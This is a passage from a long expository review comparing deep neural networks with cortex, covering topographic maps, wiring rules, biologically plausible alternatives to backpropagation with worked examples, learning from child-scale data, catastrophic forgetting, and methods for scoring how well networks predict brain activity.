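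Adding the spatial loss lowered the network's accuracy at classifying objects from 48.5% to 43.9%. The network also needed shorter simulated fibres to connect active units in successive layers, although it was not trained to shorten them. This supports the idea that cortical maps reduce the amount of wiring the brain needs.

Other work suggests that a network can learn the features behind some of these maps without a spatial layout. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) took the features of a network trained without such a layout and arranged them smoothly on a sheet. Regions for faces and scenes appeared, along with larger divisions between animate and inanimate things and between big and small objects.

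In 2025 Zejin Lu and colleagues extended the approach by letting filters differ across the image, unlike in a convolutional network, while encouraging neighbouring units to have similar weights. Their network developed orientation maps and category regions. It also resembled people more than convolutional networks did in where in an image it recognised objects best. In the same year, Neil Rathi and colleagues applied the approach to language by adding a spatial loss to a transformer trained on text. Its units formed clusters resembling those in the brain's language areas.

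Some maps may be harder to reproduce. Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, found a gradient in people's left visual cortex that runs through regions responding to bodies, hands, tools and other objects people handle. If this map depends on experience of using things, training on photographs alone may not produce it.

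Mammalian vision also doesn't require smooth maps. In 2005 Kenichi Ohki and colleagues found that neighbouring neurons in rat V1, unlike those in cats, respond most strongly to unrelated orientations.

### Which neurons connect to which

Even where neurons with different preferences are mixed together, their connections can be selective. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) examines about a cubic millimetre of cortex from one mouse. Researchers had recorded the activity of an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched videos, then used electron microscopy to trace connections in the same tissue. The analysis followed the outputs of 148 neurons to 4,811 others.

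Ding and colleagues tested whether neurons connect to similar partners simply because similar neurons are close together. They compared each neuron's partners with neurons whose dendrites came within five micrometres of its axon but formed no synapse with it. The partners responded more like the neuron than the unconnected neurons did. This was true within V1, within higher visual areas, and for both forward and feedback connections between V1 and the higher areas.

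The team used a deep network, trained to predict each neuron's responses, to separate what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. A neuron's axon tended to run near neurons that were similar to it in either respect, but among these nearby neurons, only similarity in what they responded to made a synapse more likely. The overall preference for similar partners also appeared when the team used recorded responses instead of the network's predictions, so it isn't an artefact of the network. Synapses between similar neurons were also larger, but the correlation was only 0.03.

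Ding and colleagues then trained a recurrent network of 1,000 units to classify images. After training, units with similar responses were more likely to have strong connections with each other, and the effect was about as large as in the mouse. Removing these connections harmed performance more than removing random connections of the same strength. In both the network and the mouse, the targets of any one unit or neuron also resembled each other more than the general preference for similar partners would predict.

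This is evidence that such wiring can help a recurrent system recognise things, but it doesn't favour this network over others as a model of the mouse. Ding and colleagues expect the same pattern in any network where connections make units respond more alike and learning favours similar responses to similar inputs, and many different networks meet those conditions. The result is also weak evidence about how the mouse acquired its connections, because Hebbian learning, which strengthens synapses between neurons that are active together, could produce the same preference as the network's error-driven training.

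### Could a patch of cortex work like a transformer?

König and Negrello's detailed hypothesis about attention in cortex matches the parts of a transformer to the cell layers in a small cortical column.

| Part of a transformer | Proposed counterpart |
|---|---|
| One element of the input, such as an image patch | The current activity of all the neurons in one column |
| Values | Signals from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 |
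| Keys | Sideways signals between columns in layers 2, 3 and 5 |
| Queries | Feedback that arrives in layer 1 |
| Turning scores into proportions | Competition through inhibitory neurons |
| Successive blocks | Successive columns or areas |

Pyramidal cells in layers 2, 3 and 5 have dendrites that reach up to layer 1, where they can receive feedback. In this proposal, a dendrite responds strongly when feedback coincides with a matching sideways signal. Inhibitory neurons would then suppress the weaker matches, and the remaining matches would determine how much of the signal from layer 4 gets through. Different groups of neurons in the same column could do this at the same time, each with different sideways inputs, much as a transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel.

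The correspondence between cortex and transformers is loose in places. In standard self-attention, each element's query comes from that element's own activity, but in the proposed cortical version it comes largely from other areas. A cortical loop also reuses the same connections, while successive transformer blocks usually have different weights. König and Negrello acknowledge that cortex does not literally compute the transformer's equations and may have no separate set of attention weights.

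The evidence for this mapping comes from anatomy and physiology that were already known. Pyramidal cells can respond strongly when inputs to their upper and lower dendrites coincide, and thalamic fibres make up only 10–15% of the synapses on the neurons they reach, so many of the other synapses could carry context. But the same facts fit other theories, including the idea that feedback carries predictions.

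König and Negrello suggest experiments that could count against their proposal. They predict that disrupting feedback should impair the selection of relevant information more than it changes the information arriving from layer 4. They also predict that neurons in one column should respond alike to simple stimuli but differ more when they respond to natural scenes. Other theories of how context affects cortex could also make both predictions. Their prediction about timing is more distinctive. Signals that a query and key match should come first, then competitive inhibition, and only then a change in how strongly the layer 4 signal gets through. A theory in which feedback simply raises or lowers a neuron's activity doesn't require that order.

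## Could cortex learn the way deep networks learn?

Feedback connections in cortex might also carry information about mistakes, which would help the brain change the right synapses. When a network with many layers gives a wrong answer, any of its connections could have contributed to the error, and most of them affect the answer only through other connections. The credit assignment problem is to work out which connections to change. Deep networks solve it with backpropagation, but nobody yet knows how cortex solves it.

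### Backpropagation on two weights

Take a chain in which an input x drives a hidden unit h through weight w₁, and h drives the output y through weight w₂. For simplicity, there are no biases and each unit passes on its total input unchanged. Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, and the correct output is 2.

1. The forward pass gives h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and y = 2 × 0.5 = 1.
2. The output is too low, with an error of 2 − 1 = 1.
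3. A weight's contribution is how much the output changes when the weight does. Raising w₂ by 0.01 raises y by 0.005, because h is 0.5. Raising w₁ by 0.01 raises h by 0.01, and w₂ doubles this, so y rises by 0.02.
4. Each weight changes by a small step size times the error times its contribution. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and w₁ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2.

The output is now 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, so the error has fallen from 1 to 0.565. Repeating the steps brings the error close to zero.

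The same update applies to every weight in a deep network: step size times the error of the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. The error of a hidden unit j comes from the errors of the units it feeds:

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

Here δₖ is the error of unit k in the next layer, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, and f′(aⱼ) is the slope of unit j's function at its current total. In the chain the slope is 1, so the hidden unit's error is 2 × 1 = 2. The computer works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and finds the contribution of every weight in a single pass.

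### Why neuroscientists doubted it

The update for w₁ depends on w₂, which corresponds to the strength of a synapse at the far end of the hidden neuron's axon. Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, called most such networks unrealistic in important respects. According to *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016), Crick noted that backpropagation, taken literally, needs information to travel rapidly back along the axon from each synapse. Axons carry substances backwards, but far too slowly for this.

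Separate feedback connections could carry the errors, but each would need the same strength as the forward connection it mirrors. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reports that pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always. Even where both connections exist, some mechanism would have to keep their strengths equal.

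The backward pass is also a separate phase, in which early layers cannot update until errors arrive from later ones, and the errors change the weights without affecting activity. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists both features as conflicts with what is known about learning in brains. Training on labelled photographs also requires a correct label for every image, whereas infants see most things without anyone naming them.

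A simpler alternative is to send every neuron the same signal. Dopamine, for example, could signal that an outcome was better than expected, and each neuron could then strengthen its recent activity. But if a million neurons vary their activity at once, the outcome carries almost no information about any one neuron's contribution. Lillicrap and colleagues note that this kind of learning slows sharply as networks grow, which is why many theorists look for error signals specific to each neuron.

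### Random feedback weights

Lillicrap and colleagues showed that feedback weights don't have to match the forward ones. They sent errors back through fixed random weights, a method they called feedback alignment. In the chain, this means replacing w₂ with a fixed number b when calculating the hidden unit's error. If b is 1, w₁ rises by 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the output still improves.

If b is −1, w₁ changes in the wrong direction and the output gets worse. But as w₁ keeps falling, h becomes negative, and the ordinary update for w₂ then pushes w₂ down until it is negative too. Learning works from then on, because the forward weight w₂ has adapted to match the sign of the feedback weight b. With small steps, the error rises from 1 to about 3.7 before falling to zero, and the weights end up near −2.4 and −0.8.

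Similarly, in larger networks, the random feedback signals were initially unrelated to those of backpropagation and came to resemble them during training, though they never matched exactly. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of test images and backpropagation 2.4%. When Lillicrap and colleagues deleted half of the forward and feedback connections at random, feedback alignment still misclassified only 2.4%.

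Random feedback removes the need for matching weights, at least on easy tasks. *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways* notes that it works poorly with deeper networks, convolutional layers, small training sets and examples that arrive in a continuous stream. Animals often have to learn under the last two conditions.

Feedback weights can also learn to resemble the forward ones. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues described a "weight mirror", which sends random activity forward and strengthens feedback connections between units whose activity is correlated. The match need not be perfect. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* identifies matching signs as the most important condition. However, the weight mirror needs time set aside to adjust the feedback weights, so it again requires a separate phase.

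### Errors as part of the network's activity

In predictive coding, the network's own activity represents the errors. Each ordinary unit has a partner, an error unit, which signals the difference between the ordinary unit's activity and the activity that the previous layer predicts for it. During learning, the correct answer fixes the output, and the hidden units settle at values that minimise the total squared error. For the chain, this total is

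½(h − w₁x)² + ½(2 − w₂h)²

and it is smallest when h = 0.9. The hidden error unit then signals 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the output error unit signals 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The hidden error is w₂ times the output error, the same relation as in backpropagation, but it arises as the activity settles. Each synapse can now use the standard update with only the activity at its two ends.

Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that such a network closely approximates backpropagation. It needs no outside program to compute errors, and it follows the same rules when predicting and learning. When no correct answer fixes the output, the error units become inactive and the weights don't change. But the network still needs matching weights, and they acknowledge that one-to-one pairs of ordinary and error units don't fit the diffuse wiring of cortex.

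In the chain, the hidden unit's activity moved from 0.5 to 0.9 before any weight changed. Earlier researchers had kept this shift tiny to imitate backpropagation. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) argues that the full shift is an advantage. In its example, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day, with an injured ear, it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens connections that both expectations share, so next time the bear also expects the smell of salmon less strongly. If activity settles before the weights change, the shared hidden unit becomes less active, which exposes the coming error about salmon. The same update then compensates by strengthening the connection to salmon.

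In simulations, this method learned faster than backpropagation when the weights changed after every example, and did better when there were few examples. It also reproduced some human behaviour. People learned that a blue background meant a push in one direction and a red background a push in the other. When the "blue" push came with the red background, their later responses to blue changed too. A small network that settled before learning showed the same change, because the push reactivated its unit for the blue context, but a network trained by backpropagation did not. However, models in which people infer the context by weighing probabilities had already explained these results, so the results are better evidence that people infer a context before learning than that cortex uses this rule.

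Error signals could instead arrive at a pyramidal cell's distant dendrites, which receive much of its feedback, while forward input arrives near the cell body. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* bases a learning model on this separation. In 2021 Alexandre Payeur and colleagues proposed that feedback to the distant dendrites turns single spikes into rapid bursts. In their model, synapses strengthen when bursts are more common than usual and weaken when bursts are rarer. A neuron could send its ordinary signal and its teaching signal at the same time, without separate phases.

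Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, found that models which compute errors within dendrites failed in simulations with more than two cortical areas. Those models also need local inhibitory neurons to copy the activity of pyramidal cells exactly. In their own model, separate pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 carry the errors and send them to cells in layer 5. This model learns continuously, without separate phases or one-to-one pairs of neurons.

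### How well the alternatives scale

These rules do well on handwritten digits, but so do many methods that fail on harder tasks. The table gives the percentage of test images that networks classified correctly. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Learning rule | Test | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feedback sent directly to each layer | CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 92.2% |
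| Feedback through small trained networks | CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 92.2% |
| Forward-Forward | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| Weight mirror | ImageNet | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Predictive coding with small nudges | ImageNet | 66.2% | 67.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results come from *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Its improved method gives each layer a small two-layer network that estimates how the layer affects the output. Gradient descent trains these small networks too, so the weight transport problem returns on a smaller scale.

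The figures for Forward-Forward and the weight mirror come from *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026). Forward-Forward, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains each layer separately to respond more strongly to real examples than to false ones. Al Mubasher and Awad found no learning rule that matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a large language model without propagating errors.

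Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) report the predictive coding result in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They nudged the output very slightly towards the correct answer, then away from it, and compared the two settled states. A version with only one nudge per image was about one percentage point less accurate. With such small nudges the rule approximates backpropagation, so the result doesn't show that the large shifts Song and colleagues favour would work on ImageNet.

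The rules that come close on ImageNet are therefore the ones that imitate backpropagation most closely. This is a limited reason to take backpropagation-like learning in cortex seriously. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that mainstream computer chips suit backpropagation better than local updates, so the alternatives are at a disadvantage that they might not have in cortex.

### Do cortical neurons receive their own error signals?

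Looking for error signals in a living brain is hard because nobody knows which neurons should change when an animal learns an ordinary skill. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by choosing which neurons controlled the task. In each of six mice, they picked eight or ten layer 5 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex and randomly divided them into two groups. Activity in the first group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the second turned it away. The mouse received sugar water if the pattern reached the target angle within 28 seconds. The mice improved over two weeks, as the second group became less active while the first stayed about the same.

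The team measured calcium signals, which indicate activity, near each neuron's cell body and further up its main dendrite. They then compared the dendritic signal with the level predicted from the signal near the cell body. In all six mice, when the pattern was turning towards the target, dendritic signals were relatively large in the first group and relatively small in the second. When it was turning away, the reverse was true. A single broadcast error signal would have shifted both groups in the same direction. In other mice, the team activated inhibitory neurons that suppress distant dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared, and learning was poor.

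*Nature* published the study in February 2026. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, its senior researcher, Mark Harnett, calls it the first biological evidence that cortex learns from neuron-specific signals. It is good evidence against a single signal for all neurons, but it falls short of backpropagation in several ways:

- Two opposite signals, one for each group, would explain the main result. Backpropagation gives each neuron an error of its own size.
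- Neurons that had no control over the pattern, but whose activity went along with one of the groups, showed that group's dendritic signals. The signals may therefore reflect which neurons are active together more than which ones cause the error.
- The chosen neurons controlled the pattern directly, like output units. Backpropagation is distinctive because it delivers errors to hidden units, and the experiment didn't test that.
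- The signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself.

Francioni and colleagues add that the signals might help with the task from moment to moment without changing any synapses. Suppressing the dendrites throughout training would disrupt this help too.

Other experiments support parts of the theories. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues found neurons in mouse V1 that responded strongly when the visual scene stopped moving while the mouse was still running, as an error neuron should. Max and colleagues cite similar responses in layers 2 and 3 of several other areas. In 2025 William Wright and colleagues watched synapses in mouse motor cortex during learning. Synapses on dendrites near the cell body strengthened when they were active together with the neuron's own output, while those on the upper dendrites strengthened when they were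 active together with neighbouring synapses. A single neuron can therefore use more than one learning rule, as the dendritic theories require. These findings don't show, however, that errors pass from area to area.

### Learning without a teacher

The objective defines a measure of error, the data supply the examples, and the learning rule determines how weights change to reduce the error. Backpropagation works with many objectives, including some that don't use labels, so the objection that it needs a teacher applies to learning from labels, not to backpropagation itself.

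In self-supervised learning, the data provide the right answers. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and its prediction is compared with the actual word. A vision network can fill in hidden patches of a photograph or predict the next frame of a video. Margalit and colleagues trained their simulated cortical sheet on another self-supervised task, called a contrastive objective, which rewards similar responses to altered copies of the same photograph and different responses to different photographs. Without the second requirement, the network could succeed by responding identically to everything.

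Animals could learn in a similar way. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that an error can come from a mismatch between what an animal expects to perceive and what it perceives. Sensory input then supplies the target for learning, but cortex would still have to get the error to the right synapses.

The choice of learning rule may also matter little for some comparisons with the brain. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) tested several rules in the same small network and found that, across the biologically plausible rules, training with labels made the network a worse match for early visual cortex. Even untrained networks can predict some brain activity.

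### What children learn from

Language models learn from far more words than children do. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organise a contest called BabyLM, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion words and word fragments, roughly 150,000 times as much. Learning grammar alone may take far less text. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the winning network learned from 100 million words and did about as well on tests of grammar as a model trained on trillions.

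In vision, the amounts are closer. A child who is awake for ten hours a day and moves their eyes three times a second has had about 80 million glimpses by age two. A typical ImageNet training run shows 1.28 million photographs about 90 times each, or 115 million presentations. But ImageNet covers its categories roughly equally, while a child sees the same few rooms, faces and toys over and over, from changing angles. In 2017 Elizabeth Clerkin and colleagues found that a handful of objects dominated what infants saw at mealtimes, and that these included many of the objects whose names children learn first.

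Researchers have tested what such experience can teach by training networks on video from infants' head-mounted cameras. In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on 200 hours of unlabeled video from one child, and the best ones reached on average about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. In the same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of recordings from one child to train a network to match video frames with the words spoken at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it picked the matching picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

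These networks had only about 1% of the child's waking experience, so a fairly general learning method can extract a lot from ordinary life. Unlike a child, Vong and colleagues' network received written transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound. But it also couldn't pick things up, control where the camera pointed or ask what something was called. Bria Long and colleagues collected a larger set of infant recordings, called BabyView, and found that networks improved with more of it but still did worse than those trained on curated photographs.

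### Learning one thing after another

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it only on adding two. It rapidly lost the first set of sums while learning the second. They also compared networks with people who had learned two lists of word pairs, where the second list paired the same first words with new partners. After mastering the second list, people could still recall about half of the first, whereas the networks recalled almost none of it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, a severe form of the interference that overlapping patterns cause. It is severe because nothing in the training on the second task protects what the network learned from the first.

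Mixing old and new examples largely prevents a network from forgetting the old ones as it learns the new. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to cortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of new and old. If they are right, networks trained on shuffled data may be reasonable models of slow learning in cortex, but they leave out the hippocampus, which makes this learning possible.

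Changing the learning rule can also reduce forgetting. Song and colleagues trained networks alternately on two groups of clothing, each with five types. Networks whose activity settled before the weights changed forgot less and relearned faster than those trained by backpropagation. But the network with active dendrites in *Avoiding Catastrophe* also resisted forgetting, even though it was trained by backpropagation, so how much a network forgets is poor evidence about which rule cortex uses.

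People can even benefit from training schedules that harm networks. In 2018 Timo Flesch and colleagues taught people to sort pictures of trees by how leafy they were in one context and by how many branches they had in another. People who practised one rule at a time later did better on a mixed test than people who had practised both together. Standard networks did worse when trained on one rule at a time, because training on the second rule erased the first.

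But adults bring decades of learning to such experiments, while many of the networks start with random weights. Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that large, extensively pretrained networks forgot much less when they learned new tasks in sequence, and that the larger ones forgot least. Some of the difference between people and small networks may therefore come from what each had learned beforehand.

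## How well do deep networks predict activity in cortex?

Researchers can test how well a network predicts cortical activity without knowing how cortex learns. They have tested this more than any other aspect of the comparison between networks and cortex, and deep networks predict activity much better than earlier models did. But the scores also depend on factors outside the network, such as how noisy the recordings are and how many recordings researchers use to link the network's units to neurons.

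### From recordings to a score

Most studies measure linear predictivity. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, did so in these steps:

1. Show the same images to a brain and a network. Record how strongly each neuron or voxel responds to each image, along with the activity of the network's units.
2. Set some images aside for the final test.
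3. Using only the remaining images, choose the network layer that best predicts the brain area.
4. For each neuron or voxel, find the weighted sum of that layer's units that best reproduces its responses to those images.
5. Use this sum to predict responses to the test images, and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual responses.
6. Divide the correlation by the noise ceiling.

The third step must not use the test images. With fifty layers to try, one would probably fit those images unusually well by luck, and the score would be too high.

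The fourth step uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (y − ŷ)² + α Σ wᵢ²

Here y is the actual response to an image and ŷ the predicted one. The first sum runs over images and the second over units. A layer often has more units than there are images to fit, so many different sets of weights can reproduce the known responses exactly, and most of them predict new responses badly. The second term penalises large weights, which stops the fit from relying on coincidences in the data. The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and researchers pick the value that best predicts responses to images left out of the fit.

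Researchers need the noise ceiling because a neuron responds differently each time it receives the same input. Suppose they show a set of images twice, and the correlation between a neuron's two sets of responses, called the reliability, is 0.64. If the noise is independent each time, 64% of the variance in either set comes from the images and 36% from noise. A perfect model would predict only the part that comes from the images, so its correlation with one set of responses would be √0.64 = 0.8, which is the noise ceiling. A network with a raw correlation of 0.48 therefore scores 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. Squaring this shows that the network explains 36% of the explainable variance. Some papers report the 0.6 and others the 36%, which can make the same result look better or worse.

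Averaging over repeated showings raises the ceiling. In the datasets Gokce and colleagues used, the average ceiling ranged from 0.30 for electrodes on people's scalps to 0.98 for electrodes in the cortex of monkeys that saw each test image 30 times. Dividing by a low ceiling magnifies errors. If the ceiling is 0.3, a chance difference of 0.03 in the raw correlation becomes 0.1 in the score.

### Comparing systems without fitting

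Representational similarity analysis (RSA) skips the regression. Suppose you record the response of many neurons to photographs of a dog, a cat and a car. For each pair of photographs, you calculate how different the two patterns of activity are, usually as one minus their correlation. You then do the same for each network:

| Pair | Cortex | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
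| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cat and car | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The differences are smaller in network A than in cortex, but they come in the same order. In network B, the dog and the car are the most alike, perhaps because both are on a street. One common score, Kendall's tau, compares every two rows of the table to see whether the same row has the larger difference in both cortex and the network. The score is the number of comparisons that match minus the number that don't, divided by the total. Network A matches cortex on all three comparisons, so it scores 1. Network B matches on only one, so it scores (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

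RSA works with few stimuli, since even 96 images make 4,560 pairs. But it weights every unit equally, so a network that has all of cortex's features in the wrong proportions gets a low score. Regression can correct the proportions.

### The studies of 2014

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 of two macaques. The animals saw 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each. Every image showed one of 64 objects, such as a car or a chair, against an unrelated background, and the object's size, position and angle often varied widely.

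The team first compared thousands of small convolutional networks with different architectures and random weights. Networks whose outputs made it easier to categorise the objects tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among randomly chosen architectures and 0.78 among those from an automatic search for good categorisers. The best of these categorisers predicted IT as well as networks found by searching directly for good predictors of IT, even though the search for categorisers used no brain data.

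Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network and developed it on different objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4, more than the top layer did. A hypothetical model given only the category of every object predicted IT less well than the network and V4 hardly at all, so the network had captured more than categories.

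Charles Cadieu and others from the same laboratory tested whether networks could also match IT at the task itself. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, they trained simple classifiers to categorise the objects in 1,960 images, using either activity recorded from two macaques or the activity of network units. To make the comparison fair, they used 80 recording sites or 80 units and added noise to the units to match the recordings. One network did as well as IT, and all three deep networks did better than V4. But none of them explained all the explainable variance in IT activity, which they predicted only about as well as V4 activity did, so a network can evidently match IT at a task and still represent the images differently.

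Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, applied RSA to functional MRI data from people and recordings from neurons in two monkeys. They used 96 images of isolated objects and 37 sets of model features, including the layers of AlexNet. AlexNet's seventh layer correlated with human IT at a tau of 0.24, compared with 0.17 for a combination of 27 older models. They estimated that a perfect model would score between 0.26 and 0.48.

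In IT, human and animal faces formed one group even though they look very different, and animate things were separate from inanimate ones. The older models mostly lacked these groupings, and AlexNet had them only weakly. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then added the outputs of three classifiers, for animate things, faces and bodies, and adjusted the weights given to these outputs and to each of AlexNet's layers. The score on images left out of this adjustment rose to 0.38, within the range they expected of a perfect model. AlexNet therefore had much of the necessary information but didn't weight it the way IT does.

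They concluded that a model of IT might need intensive training on labelled images. But AlexNet was also deeper than the older models and had learned from far more images, so the labels may not have been the reason it did better. Large networks trained without labels now predict visual cortex about as well as those trained with them.

### Do layers line up with areas?

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also compared AlexNet's layers with early visual cortex, the areas at the start of the visual pathway. These are the tau scores:

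| AlexNet layer | Early visual cortex | Human IT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 8 (category scores) | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Early layers generally match early areas best, and late layers match late areas best. However, the first layer matched almost nothing, and the last, which scores each of the thousand ImageNet categories, fitted IT worse than the layer before it. No layer of AlexNet matched early areas as well as a plain silhouette of the object, which scored 0.21.

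Part of this correspondence arises because receptive fields grow from layer to layer in any convolutional network, but training matters too. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks with the same architecture but different training. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V4 activity came later than the one that best predicted V1 activity. In an untrained network, and in those trained on a few simpler tasks such as finding edges or solving jigsaws, the same layer was best for both areas.

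The order of the layers is more consistent than the exact pairing of layers with areas. Gokce and colleagues ranked each network's layers by how well they predicted a given stage of the visual system, then compared the rankings between datasets. Rankings from two sets of human functional MRI recordings correlated at 0.83 to 0.89. Rankings from human functional MRI and from electrode recordings in monkeys correlated at 0.83 for the higher areas but only 0.54 for the earliest ones. A match between a particular layer and area, such as layer 5 and V4, may therefore hold for one dataset and fail for another.

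### Hearing and language

In 2018 Alexander Kell and colleagues trained a network to recognise words and musical genres from sound, then used it to predict functional MRI responses to 165 everyday sounds. A review, *The application of eXplainable artificial intelligence in studying cognition*, describes a model of this kind that predicted both primary auditory cortex and the surrounding areas better than a standard model built from sound filters. Kell's network also showed an order like the one in vision. Its middle layers best fit primary auditory cortex, and its later layers best fit the surrounding areas.

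Later work mostly supports this. In 2023 Greta Tuckute and colleagues tested many more audio networks, and most of them predicted brain responses better than the filter model and showed the same order of layers. But some advanced speech systems did much less well, and networks trained on speech with background noise did better than those trained on clean speech. Doing well at an engineering task is not enough for good predictions if the task is easier than everyday hearing.

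The best-known result on language looked even stronger. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of people reading sentences or listening to stories. The best transformers explained nearly all the explainable variance in two of the three datasets, and models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain recordings better. But the ceilings on what a model could explain were low, at correlations of about 0.3 or less, because the team based them on how well other people's responses predicted a given person's. A model that reaches a ceiling of 0.3 still leaves about 91% of the variance in the recordings unexplained.

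Later studies have made the link with next-word prediction less clear. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 functional MRI studies, 22 of which used regression. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. In one, by Richard Antonello and colleagues, each doubling of model size raised scores by about the same amount.

A larger model also gives the regression more features, which can raise the score by itself. One of the studies in the review, by Lin and colleagues, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and counted only the trained model's improvement over the untrained one. By this measure, larger models had no advantage and sometimes did worse.

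Another study, by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues, found that models trained on 100 million words, an amount a child might hear, already came close to the highest scores for matching brain activity. Training on billions more improved their next-word prediction but not their match to the brain. A third study found that part of the match remained after controlling for how well models predicted words. These results suggest that learning to predict text gives a model features that help predict activity in language areas, but that becoming extremely good at predicting text adds little.

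Training models to follow instructions improved brain alignment by 6% on average in one study of 25 models, but made no significant difference in another once the researchers accounted for model size.

### What more training adds

Gokce and colleagues tested over 600 vision models on eight datasets, which included electrode recordings from macaques and three kinds of recordings from people. Most of the models came from an earlier project, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). These models were trained on as few as 565 labelled images and as many as 1.4 million, and the largest had 304 million weights. The researchers used a dozen bigger models, some trained on more than two billion images, to check the trends.

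Alignment rose with training and then levelled off in every dataset. The team described this with the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where S is the alignment score and X is the number of training images, the number of weights or the amount of computation. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. As X grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and S approaches E, the plateau. For example, if α is 0.5 and X is large, using four times as many images halves the remaining gap. More images helped more than more weights did. The bigger models followed the same curves, so the levelling off isn't limited to the networks used to fit them.

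Architecture mattered most when training data were scarce. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with loops, aligned well after very little training, while vision transformers aligned less well. The gap shrank with more training images, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. Convolution builds in the assumption that a feature is worth detecting wherever it appears, whereas a transformer has to learn this from examples. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* also reports that different architectures predicted human visual areas equally well after training and fitting. A good score from a well-trained network is therefore little help in deciding which architecture is closer to cortex.

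Training on brain recordings raised scores slightly above the plateau. Gokce and colleagues first fitted the weighted sums that link a network to a brain, then held those sums fixed and adjusted the network itself, alternating between brain data and ImageNet photographs. In a small vision transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy at naming objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Two convolutional networks gained little or nothing. The changes carried over from one kind of recording to another, which suggests that the networks had learned something about vision rather than just the quirks of one scanner.

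The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the weighted sums. This changes nothing in the network, so two studies can give the same network different scores simply because one had more data. The form of the link between network and brain also makes a difference. Gokce and colleagues compared ordinary weighted sums with an attention-based method that pools data from several people or animals and uses less than a tenth as many adjustable numbers:

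| Recordings | Weighted sums | Pooled attention |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in macaque V1, V4 and IT | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Human functional MRI, two datasets | 0.69 and 0.46 | 0.72 and 0.49 |
| Human MEG (magnetic fields outside the head) | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Human EEG (electrodes on the scalp), two datasets | 0.25 and 0.45 | 0.26 and 0.43 |

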